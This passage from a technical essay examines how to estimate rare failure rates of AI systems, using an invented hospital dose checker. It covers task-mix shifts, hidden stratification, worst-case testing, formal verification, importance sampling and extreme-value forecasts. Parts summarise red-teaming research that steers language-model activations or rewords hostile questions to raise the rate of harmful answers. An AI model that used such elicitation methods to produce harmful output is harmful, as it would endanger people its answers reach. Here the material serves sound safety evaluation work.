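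Drug researchers face the same difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for adverse events before applying the rule of three to a trial that found none. In operation, even a thorough search may not show whether a decision was correct. When a monitor makes a car brake, the collision it may have prevented never happens, so the assessor has to simulate what would have happened without the braking. Salako and Muhammad leave the uncertainty in such judgements out of their model, so their limits near one in a billion apply only if the grading is practically free of error. By the rule of three, showing that a grader wrongly passes fewer than one decision in a billion would itself take three billion checked decisions.

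## When the cases tested differ from the cases met in use

If a checker handles 300,000 test orders without a dangerous mistake, the result supports a claim of reliability only for that mix of orders. A checker with uneven capabilities may fail far more often on wards that send it a different mix.

### One weak task type

Suppose the hospital sorts its orders into task types. If type *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of all orders and the checker fails on a fraction *pᵢ* of them, its overall failure probability is:

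*p* = Σ *wᵢ* · *pᵢ*

This is the earlier sum over all possible demands, with similar demands grouped, so a single measured rate still describes one checker in one hospital.

Suppose the checker fails on one order in 10,000 for every type of medicine except liquids. It fails on 5% of liquid orders because it sometimes confuses millilitres with milligrams, although pharmacists find these orders routine. (These figures are invented.) The developer took its test orders from a hospital that gives nearly all its patients tablets, so liquids make up only 0.1% of the test. Liquid orders are more common in a general hospital, and more common still in a stroke unit, where many patients cannot swallow tablets.

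| Where the orders come from | Share of liquid medicines | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's test | 0.1% | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| General hospital | 2% | 11 in 10,000 |
| Stroke unit | 20% | 101 in 10,000 |

In the general hospital, liquids account for one order in 50 and about nine failures in ten.

Under the zero-failure bound, a test of 3,000 orders with no failures supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. For this checker, that claim would be false in the general hospital, and the failure rate in the stroke unit would be ten times the claimed limit. The checker would still pass the developer's test about 64% of the time, because the test would include only about three liquid orders. A checker that failed on one order in 10,000 for every type, including liquids, would pass 74% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes the two. If the 3,000 orders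 came from the general hospital, the first checker would pass only about 4% of the time.

A longer test with the wrong mix does not help. It only measures the figure of 1.5 in 10,000 more precisely.

If no task type is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test, the change of mix can raise the failure probability to at most *k* times its value in the test. Liquids are 20 times as common in the general hospital, and the failure probability there is about seven times as high. The limit of *k* applies even to task types nobody has named, but the hospital can check the condition only for types it can count. There is no limit if the test leaves out a type of order that occurs in use.

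### Testing each task type separately

The hospital can protect itself by testing each task type separately. Suppose it defines 50 types and wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the checker fails on fewer than one in 1,000 orders of each type. The checker must then handle 3,000 orders of each type without a failure, or 150,000 in total, 50 times as many as for a claim about one fixed mix. The claim holds however the mix of those 50 types changes, because the overall failure rate is an average of the rates for each type and cannot exceed the highest of them.

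The 150,000 orders are enough if the hospital will reject the checker unless all 50 types pass. A checker with even one type above the limit then has at most a 5% chance of approval. But the hospital may prefer to approve the types that pass and exclude the others through the operating limits. It could then wrongly approve any of the 50. If every type were just above the limit, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would pass. To be 95% confident that all its approvals are correct, the hospital needs 99.9% confidence in each type. That takes about 6,900 clean orders per type, or 345,000 in total.

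Even a checker that failed on only one order in 10,000 of every type would almost never pass these tests, because they allow no failures and it would produce about 15 in 150,000 orders. If the hospital instead decided before testing to allow up to three failures per type, it would need about 388,000 orders, and this checker would pass about two times in three.

Finding a very weak type takes far fewer tests than showing that a type is strong. If the developer in the example had spread its 3,000 orders evenly, with 60 of each type, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure on liquids. It makes sense to start with a small, even test like this and do the long runs only if nothing alarming turns up.

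Rare types are hard to test, however much a hospital spends, because real examples arrive slowly. In a hospital with 1,000 orders a day, a type that makes up 0.1% of them arrives about once a day, so collecting 3,000 real examples would take more than eight years. To show that each of the 50 types meets the hospital's own limit of one failure in 100,000, it would need 15 million orders.

A second hospital can also use the results by type, multiplying each type's failure rate by that type's share of its own cases to estimate how the checker would perform there. Gans recommends weighting AI benchmark scores in the same way, using records of actual use. Where no such records exist, he suggests publishing the spread of scores across subjects or the score of the weakest tenth, and for a safety decision the weakest scores matter more than any average.

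### Task types that nobody has listed

Liquid medicines became a task type in the example only because someone thought to separate them. When nobody separates such a group, good overall results can conceal failures within it. Researchers in medical imaging call this problem *hidden stratification*, and Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described the clinically meaningful failures it causes in a 2020 paper. A model that detects collapsed lungs, for example, might learn to look for the drain that doctors insert to treat them. It would then do well on treated patients and badly on those who still need the diagnosis.

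According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), such failures often concentrate in groups that share some feature of equipment, anatomy or demographics, and the information hospitals record does not always identify those groups. Some training methods improve a model's performance on the group where it does worst, but someone typically has to define the groups first.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could find the groups by itself. A general-purpose image model first turned each image into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering program then used those numbers and the diagnostic model's predictions to sort the images into 15 groups, without access to the correct diagnoses or patient records. The team formed the groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, so a group was less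 likely to look weak by chance.

To check the method, the team added a hospital tag to some chest X-rays and bright vertical lines to others, more often for patients with the disease, so that a diagnostic model would learn to rely on these marks. An analysis based on the lines alone missed the much larger differences in accuracy that the tags caused. The clustering program had no information about either mark, but its groups revealed those differences.

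The team then used unaltered chest X-rays and a model that recognises enlarged hearts. The model was about 90% accurate on most groups of images, but less than 60% accurate on some. When the team divided the same images by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, its accuracy was not that low on any group.

The most extreme result came from photographs of skin lesions, where the model was right on only 5% of one group of 738 lesions, 17 of them malignant. Even if it missed all 17 cancers, it must have raised false alarms on more than nine in ten of the harmless lesions. False alarms lead to needless biopsies, but they belong in a lower severity class than missed cancers, and 17 cancers are too few to show how often the model misses them. An assessor can use low accuracy to find a weakness, but not to judge how dangerous it is. The group contained only about 1% of the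 test images, so its errors added about one percentage point to the overall error rate.

These successes leave a regulator with several problems. Nobody knows the true groups in real data, so Bissoto and colleagues could not measure how many weak groups the program missed. The chest X-ray groups did not match age, sex or ethnicity, and a hospital cannot define its operating limits with only a label such as "group 11". The skin-image groups did correspond to visible features such as colour and size, but dividing the lesions by those features alone did not reveal the weakness. Later work such as *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) aims to explain the weak groups as well as find them.

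The method is also too coarse to find rare types. With about 22,000 test X-rays and 15 groups, the average group has about 1,500 images. A type that made up 0.1% of the images would have only 22, which would probably be grouped with more common types. No clustering program could find a type that was missing from the collection. Discovery methods are therefore a good way to add to the list of task types, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the list is complete.

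### Dividing the input space into cells

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides all possible inputs into small cells instead of named task types and estimates a failure rate for each cell. The overall failure probability is again the sum of these rates, each weighted by its cell's share of the operational profile.

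Dong and colleagues demonstrated the method on an artificial problem in which a model classifies points in a square. Each cell must be small enough that all its points belong to the same class. They estimated a safe cell size from the distances between points of different classes, which gave a grid of 250 by 250, or 62,500 cells. They then estimated how often inputs would fall in each cell by smoothing the recorded data into a continuous distribution.

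To estimate a cell's failure rate, they ran the model on random points inside it. Where a cell contained labelled data, they treated the label as the correct answer for the whole cell. Most cells in a realistic problem contain no data, and for those they treated the model's own most frequent answer as correct.

If every cell counts equally, the model's failure rate in this example is 0.30%. The rate is 0.49% when cells are weighted by the operational profile, because the model tended to fail near the boundary between classes, where inputs were also common. A developer who ignored the profile would have underestimated the failure probability by more than a third.

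But the model got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, nearly four times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low failure rate across cells as a sign that the model is robust. If the test points were typical of use, however, their error rate is also an estimate of the same failure probability, and a difference this large is a reason to question the method's assumptions.

The rule for empty cells is a likely source of error. If the model is consistently wrong throughout a cell, its most frequent answer is wrong too, and the method records the cell as free of failures. An uneven system may have just this kind of weakness. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a strong assumption if the model has "failure regions" where it does worse than random guessing. They suggest finding these regions by other means or paying people to label more of the inputs.

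Other assumptions are also hard to meet. The recorded data must reflect actual use, but developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of case for training. The method also treats the errors in its many estimates as independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is difficult to justify. For a dose checker, it is doubtful even that a cell has one correct answer, because an order just below the safe maximum and one just above it may differ by a single digit, whereas pictures of two different objects usually differ in many pixels.

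The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values that describe an input. With 250 divisions for each value, two values give 62,500 cells and five give nearly a trillion. A small 256-by-256-pixel colour image has 196,608 values. Dong and colleagues train a second network to compress each of these images into as few as eight numbers. They estimate the operational profile in this compressed form, then test the model on small variations of a random sample of the original images.

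This makes the calculation possible, but every variation starts from an image already collected. The method can reveal that a model fails when a familiar scene becomes slightly noisier, but not that it fails on a kind of scene missing from the data. It therefore needs the same complete collection of cases as testing by type. Like learning assurance, it does at least make the assumptions explicit.

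### Why users meet the long gaps

Gans's model gives a theoretical reason to expect that users will often meet tasks that the AI system covers poorly. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the correct answer at randomly scattered *knowledge points* and estimates the answers in between. The correct answer follows a Brownian motion, a path of random ups and downs, so it becomes harder to predict further from a knowledge point.

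For a task at distance *a* from the knowledge point on one side and *b* from the point on the other, the system's expected squared error is:

*a* · *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The error is zero at a knowledge point and largest in the middle of a gap. On the bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, the error reaches 0.5 in the middle of a short span and 2 in the middle of a long one. The average error over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

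A benchmark with one set of questions for each gap gives long and short gaps equal weight. Users whose tasks are spread evenly along the line meet the long ones more often, as the walker on the bridge did. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. The average gap they meet is:

average gap × (1 + CV²)

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. The bridge's spans have a standard deviation of 3 metres, so CV² is 0.36 and the formula gives the earlier figure of 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 metres. When the points are scattered at random, CV is 1 and users face twice the error the benchmark measures. If losses grow with the square of that error, as they might when large mistakes are especially harmful, the benchmark understates that part of the loss by a factor of three.

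The model also shows how a benchmark can give a small improvement as much credit as a large one. Suppose a developer can add one pylon to each 10-metre stretch of the bridge. Placing it in the middle of the 8-metre span cuts the average span underfoot from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while placing it in the middle of the 2-metre span cuts the average only to 6.6. The plain average of the three resulting spans is 3.3 metres either way, so a benchmark that counts every span equally would score the two placements the same.

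These results depend on different assumptions. The formula with CV² holds for almost any pattern of gaps, provided that tasks are spread evenly and the gap lengths have finite variance. The exact factors of two and three require randomly scattered points. In more than one dimension, users still land in large empty regions more often than a count of regions would suggest, but the formula for their average error may not hold. Gans's finding that larger systems stay just as uneven assumes that new knowledge shrinks all gaps in proportion. A developer who deliberately filled the longest gaps would make the system more even.

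The assumption that tasks are spread evenly matters most for the hospital. If nine tenths of the walkers' steps fell on the short spans, they would step on spans averaging 2.6 metres, compared with the plain average of 5. Something similar could happen at the hospital if common prescriptions were also common in the training data. Gans does not fit his model to any real system, so the hospital would have to check its own orders to find out.

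## Why passing hard cases does not vouch for routine ones

Testing every task type separately takes many cases, so a developer may prefer to test only the hardest and assume that the checker will handle easier orders at least as well. Engineers reason this way about physical products. They bend a wing under more than the heaviest load it should meet in service, and if it holds, they don't repeat the test at every lighter load. They run electronics in a hot chamber on a shaking table, and if they keep working, they trust them in a cool, steady cabin.

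### Two premises of worst-case testing

This reasoning depends on *monotonicity*: failure does not become more likely as the stress falls. If *s*(*x*) is the stress in case *x* and *p*(*x*) is the probability of failure, then:

if *s*(*x*) ≤ *s*(*y*), then *p*(*x*) ≤ *p*(*y*)

A test at the highest stress covers every milder case if the engineers have chosen the right measure of stress. A bracket may survive shaking at 200 cycles per second but crack at 40, because 40 is its natural frequency. Engineers understand resonance, so they test the whole range of frequencies.

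They also rely on *continuity*, which means that similar cases give similar results. A useful version limits how fast the output *f* can change:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* · |*x* − *y*|

Suppose a wing tip rises by at most 3 centimetres for each extra tonne of load, so *L* is 3. If we measure the tip once, at 50 tonnes, and find it 30 centimetres short of the danger point, we know the wing is safe at any load up to 60 tonnes without measuring again.

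This second premise was already doubtful for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that assessors cannot assume continuity in digital systems, because these turn inputs into outputs in discontinuous ways. For example, a conventional dosing program might read any weight up to 300 as kilograms and anything above 300 as grams. Changing the entry from 300 to 301 would then cut the patient's supposed weight, and the maximum dose, about a thousandfold. A tester can find that threshold in the code and try both sides of it, but a trained model has no such line of code to inspect. Many neural networks are continuous in the strict mathematical sense, but *L* can be so large that a tiny change in the input reverses the decision.

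Software also has no obvious load to increase, so testers cannot easily rank its inputs from mild to severe.

### Human difficulty as a measure of stress

People often judge how hard a test is for a language model by how hard it is for humans. Suppose the dose checker handles 3,000 difficult orders without a failure, all for patients with failing kidneys who take ten other drugs. This result supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 on such orders. The claim would extend to routine orders under monotonicity, the assumption that the checker fails no more often on orders humans find easier, but without that assumption the test supports no claim about routine orders.

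In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined how well a problem's difficulty for people predicts a model's errors. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and the editing of text and data. They worded each problem in 15 ways and scored its difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people that volunteers expected to fail it. Unscrambling one three-letter word scored 18, and unscrambling one 16-letter word scored 97.

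The models made more errors as problems got harder for humans, so human difficulty was a useful predictor of errors. But they were rarely error-free even on the easiest problems. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard problems, with no clear gain on easy ones except in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. In a second study, people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on easy problems.

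These models are now old, and Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Their results still show why a correlation between easier tasks and better performance is not enough, because the pattern generally held for averages but failed for individual cases. A checker could therefore do better overall on routine orders than on hard ones and still be dangerous on one routine type, such as liquid medicines.

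Newer models also fail at things people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as tracing a tangled rope or counting separate fields in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved nine items, or 10.6%, and failed every item in 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time, solved 3.5%. Extra reasoning barely helped, but agents that could write their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. These results show that success on hard reasoning tests is a poor guide to simple visual work. They do not estimate how often models fail on ordinary pictures, because the tasks were designed to defeat a system that takes in a picture only once.

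The word puzzles that are hard for people are only partly the ones that are hard for models. According to *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit", while models missed them about 98% of the time. Models can also solve puzzles that people get wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, as in Zhou's study.

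There is some evidence that what models find difficult becomes more like what people find difficult as models grow. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) compared how people and open-weight models rank seven sentence structures by difficulty, and found that larger models' rankings were closer to the human one. The main mismatch was in garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation and which models found harder than the other structures. A single such mismatch is enough to invalidate worst-case testing. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which studied the marking of pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed with one another on a question and how well models matched their marks.

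Sorting cases into task types does not fully solve the problem either. *BrainBench* (2026) contains 100 commonsense questions meant to be trivial for people. Eight models from the Claude and GPT families all failed the same three questions in every run and passed the same ten in every run. One category, questions about actions that defeat their own purpose, included questions of both kinds. A developer who tested only a few questions from that category could have concluded that the models always pass such questions or always fail them.

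### Small changes to a solved problem

If a model's capabilities are continuous, a model that has solved a problem should also solve a slightly different version. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles by changing a few words or numbers in each. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday.

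Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. The 100 people tested did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the real ones. An assessor who tested the models only on the real riddles, which people find harder, would have expected them to do even better on the altered ones. The team ran the models without extended reasoning, and using it might have prevented some of the errors.

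In this experiment, the more completely the models had memorised a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely they were to solve an altered version. Familiarity was therefore not a reliable measure of how hard a riddle was for the models, although it might seem a better one than human difficulty. A dose checker could fail in the same way by approving a daily order for methotrexate, which arthritis patients take once a week and which can kill them if taken every day. The mistaken order may differ by only one word from thousands of correct ones.

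The hospital wants a checker specifically for the rare order that departs from the usual pattern. Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that it is rational for a model to look for a trick in a question worded like a riddle, because most such questions contain one. This is a fair defence of the model's average performance, but it doesn't cover those rare orders.

Irrelevant details can also cause errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to problems from a graduate economics exam. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on average, and by about 21 points on problems that a model had solved at least half the time without the red herring. It fell most on problems the models rated as easy. The models' ratings identified the very hardest problems but otherwise barely tracked their success. A developer therefore cannot simply substitute a model's own difficulty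 ratings for difficulty for humans.

Stronger models cope better with changes in wording, though Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording still hurt some leading agents. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) used a stricter score that requires a model to follow ten similar versions of an instruction. For instructions about a reply's word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% on the ordinary score to 88% on the strict one. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, fell from 83% to 40%.

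Some apparent failures on easy problems come from faults in the tests. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one kind of answer to each item, then noticed that other answers also made sense. Accepting these raised people's score on the real riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. The contrast between people and models remained under both scoring rules, so faulty items do not explain it. They also cannot explain much of the gap on the visual tasks, where each of the three people matched the answer key on at least 94% of items. *BrainBench* has no formal comparison with people, so its three unsolved questions could be faulty. Before counting an error on a routine case, an assessor should have several people answer it independently, which takes little time if the case really is easy.

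### Proofs for every input in a region

When the input is a short list of numbers, engineers can sometimes replace the assumption of continuity with a proof. *Formal verification* of a neural network means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a region. Suppose a tiny network takes one number *x* between 0 and 2 and calculates:

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1)

The developer must show that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so *y* cannot exceed 2. This limit is correct but too loose, because it combines the largest first term with the smallest second term, which never occur at the same *x*. The verification program splits the range of *x* into four equal parts and repeats the calculation for each. The upper limits are now 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which proves the condition for all of the infinitely many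 values of *x*.

A standard test for verification programs is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and chooses among five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. A typical condition is that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and 300 units that can be active or inactive. That gives 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, but the verification program can rule out large groups of them at once. Because there are only five inputs, all with a physical meaning, one proof can cover a whole class of encounters.

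Researchers now attempt much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG16, an image classifier. The largest network was the same size a year earlier, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A network's inclusion in the contest does not mean that a tool proved anything about it, because tools can run out of time.

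Language models are far beyond this range. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG16. One set of problems in the 2026 contest used two image classifiers built as transformers, the architecture behind language models. Researchers had cut these classifiers down to fewer than 80,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify, and they were right only about 60% of the time.

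The regions for images are also very small. In the transformer problems, each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture may move up or down by one step on a scale of 255. This allows up to 3³⁰⁷² images, far more than anyone could test, but they would all look the same to a person. A proof that the network gives them all the same label establishes continuity around that picture, but it does not show that the label is correct or how the network will handle pictures outside the region, let alone a different task. A detector could be provably stable around 1,000 photographs of aircraft against cloud and still miss every white aircraft above snow.

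An assessor also needs evidence that the proof is sound. Ladner and colleagues warn that the result for a case very close to the limit can change with how the network is run, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. The competition organisers award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for a wrong one. Two researchers built the second-placed tool in two months with an AI coding agent, which makes independent checks of its results especially important.

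Verification can restore monotonicity too, if the developer can name the variable that measures stress. The 2026 contest included 50 monotonicity problems on the collision-avoidance networks, and its new specification language can compare two runs of the same network. The hospital could use this approach if a small network calculated a risk score from the dose and the patient's age, weight and kidney function. The developer might then prove that raising the dose, with the other inputs fixed, never lowers the score. If the network flagged one dose, it would also flag every larger dose of that drug for the same patient, much as a wing that breaks under one load will break under a heavier one.

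That proof would apply only after other software had turned the doctor's order into numbers. If a language model did this and read 5 millilitres as 5 milligrams, the verified network would correctly score the wrong dose. "ml" and "mg" differ by one letter, and no proof about small changes in a number covers the conversion of the order into numbers.

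## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A test of *n* cases without a failure supports an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate at 95% confidence, so 10,000 graded orders can't show that the rate is below three in 10,000. To support a lower limit, testers can sample dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, search a simulator for likely failures, or extrapolate from near-misses. All of these methods rely on assumptions about where failures occur in place of the missing trials, and those assumptions can be false when a system's capabilities are uneven.

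### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, testers draw cases from a new distribution *q* that makes failures more common, then weight each result to undo the change. If *p*(*x*) is the share of case *x* in actual use and *F*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *n* cases is:

estimated failure probability = (1/*n*) Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)] · *F*(*xᵢ*)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that drip infusions for newborns make up one in 1,000 of the hospital's orders, and the dose checker fails on 1% of them and on nothing else. The checker's failure probability is then one in 100,000 per order, so 2,000 ordinary orders would almost certainly include no failure. The hospital instead makes half of its 2,000 test orders infusions for newborns, which gives each infusion a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If the checker fails on ten of the 1,000 infusions, the estimate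 is 10 × 0.002 / 2,000, or one in 100,000. The hospital would need about a million ordinary orders to see ten failures.

The estimate is correct on average only if *q* gives every case on which the system can fail some chance of being tested. Suppose the checker also fails whenever an order contains one clinic's abbreviation, which happens in one order in 10,000. The true failure probability is now 11 in 100,000. If the hospital leaves that clinic's orders out of the test, the estimate stays at one in 100,000, no matter how many other orders the hospital tests.

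Including the clinic in its natural proportion barely helps. The other 1,000 test orders have a 90% chance of containing no such abbreviation, in which case the estimate is 11 times too low. If one appears, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about one in 1,000, which is nine times too high. These errors would cancel out over many repetitions of the test, but the hospital will run it only once.

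Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried the method on models small enough for them to find the true answers by brute force. They estimated how often each model, given random text of a certain kind, would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Two versions of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that would trigger the token, came closest to the true values.

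That success depended partly on a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the uncorrected estimates on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, which a regulator could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

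Parulekar and Liu's alternative, *multilevel splitting*, breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If *s* measures closeness to the event, which occurs at level *L*_K, then:

P(*s* ≥ *L*_K) = P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) · P(*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁) · … · P(*s* ≥ *L*_K | *s* ≥ *L*_(K−1))

One way to estimate the probability of a rare failure is to divide the path to it into more likely steps and multiply their probabilities. Six steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. At each step, the program keeps the cases that came closest to failure and makes varied copies of them. Parulekar and Liu varied the model's internal activations instead of its text. Their estimates were less biased than those of the strongest competing method but more scattered from token to token, and they severely underestimated some probabilities where they had assumed the wrong distribution for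 the activations.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to larger models' complete answers. They altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted those answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. Their estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison excluded questions that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so it doesn't show whether the method is accurate for much rarer failures.

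They also found that an estimate for one wording of a question may not apply to another. When they reworded a hostile question about gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Their method requires access to the model's weights, which a hospital buying a commercial checker would probably not have.

### Searching a simulator for likely failures

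*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail in a simulator. The search program chooses a disturbance at each moment, such as a sensor error or a pilot's late turn. Among all sequences of disturbances *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*_T that end in a failure, it looks for the one with the highest probability:

P(*a*₁) · P(*a*₂) · … · P(*a*_T)

The probability of each disturbance may depend on what has happened so far. A collision that requires three disturbances, each with a probability of one in 100, has a probability of one in a million. A collision that requires ten everyday disturbances, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in 1,000. The search would favour the second, although a test designer looking for dramatic events might never think of it.

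*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports such a search on a prototype of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. The researchers found several categories of near mid-air collision and reported them to the developers. They also stress-tested ACAS X relative to TCAS, which increased their confidence that the new system was safer. These results contributed to the certification case that led RTCA, the standards body behind DO-178C, to accept ACAS X.

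Later work improved the search and extended it to other systems. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the earlier tree search, and did so more efficiently. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) looked for inconsistent flight-path predictions that requirements-based tests might miss. Their method found more failures than the methods they compared it with, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

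A developer can fix the failures that a search finds, but cannot use the probability of the most likely one as an upper limit on the total failure probability. If 1,000 other paths to failure were each half as likely, the total would be about 500 times that probability. The search can find only failures that the simulator can produce, and it is much harder without some measure of progress towards failure, such as a shrinking distance between two aircraft.

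### Extrapolating from near-misses

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. In its *peaks-over-threshold* form, they choose a high threshold *u* and fit a curve to the amounts by which observations exceed it. Let *X* be a score for how close a case came to failure. The probability that it exceeds the threshold by more than *y* is approximately:

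P(*X* > *u* + *y*) ≈ P(*X* > *u*) · (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far scores typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly larger excesses become rarer. When ξ is 0, the last factor becomes e^(−*y*/σ). Extreme scores are more common than in this case if ξ is positive, and scores have a maximum if ξ is negative.

Suppose the dose checker fails when an order's score exceeds 10. In a test of 10,000 orders, no score reaches 10, but 100 exceed 5, by an average of 0.5. With ξ = 0, σ is 0.5, and the estimated failure probability is:

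0.01 × e^(−5/0.5) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷

That is about one in 2.2 million, far below the limit of three in 10,000 that the clean test supports. But with the same average excess and ξ = 0.2, the estimate is one in 53,000, about 42 times higher. One hundred near-misses are barely enough to distinguish the two curves.

A larger problem is that the method assumes unseen failures arise from the same process as the near-misses. Mathematicians have proved that the formula fits a wide range of distributions if the threshold is high enough, but this doesn't establish that a particular test has reached that threshold or that it includes every cause of failure.

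Suppose all 100 near-misses involve doses close to the safe maximum, where the checker gradually becomes less reliable. A second cause of failure is confusion between millilitres and milligrams in one kind of liquid order, which makes up one order in 50,000. These orders always score 12 instead of approaching the limit gradually. A test of 10,000 orders has an 82% chance of including none of them. The curve may then fit every observed score perfectly and still put the failure probability at one in 2.2 million, when it is really about one in 49,000. Collecting more near-misses of the first kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

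An isolated weak task type can behave like this second cause, because orders of other types do not get gradually closer to it, and orders of the weak type are either absent from the test or already failing.

### Forecasts of rare language-model behaviour

Developers of language models would like to predict the worst behaviour among millions of questions after testing only a few thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each question's *elicitation probability*, *p*, the chance that the model behaves badly when someone asks that question once. Even if the model has never misbehaved on a question, *p* may be one in 10,000, so it can serve as a measure of near-misses. Jones and colleagues convert *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

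log P(score > ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

This is the peaks-over-threshold form with ξ = 0. If the riskiest question in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the line holds, the exponent shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, so the forecast *p* is about 0.2% for the riskiest question in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

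The team tested such forecasts on Claude models with questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 and compared it with the observed value:

| Forecasting method | Average error | Share of forecasts that were too low |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the highest scores | 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) | 34% |
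| Normal distribution fitted to all scores | 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250) | 72% |

The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the observed value 72% of the time. This is accurate enough to help decide which risks to investigate, but far too rough to show that a system meets a fixed limit. In most of these tests, *p* was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment that sampled many answers per question had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment questions from the same source and did not study changes in the mix of questions.

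Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the highest risk among unseen questions, but under easy conditions. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions into a test set and a deployment set. The deployment set was only slightly more than twice as large as the test set, and both sets would have contained rewordings of the same questions.

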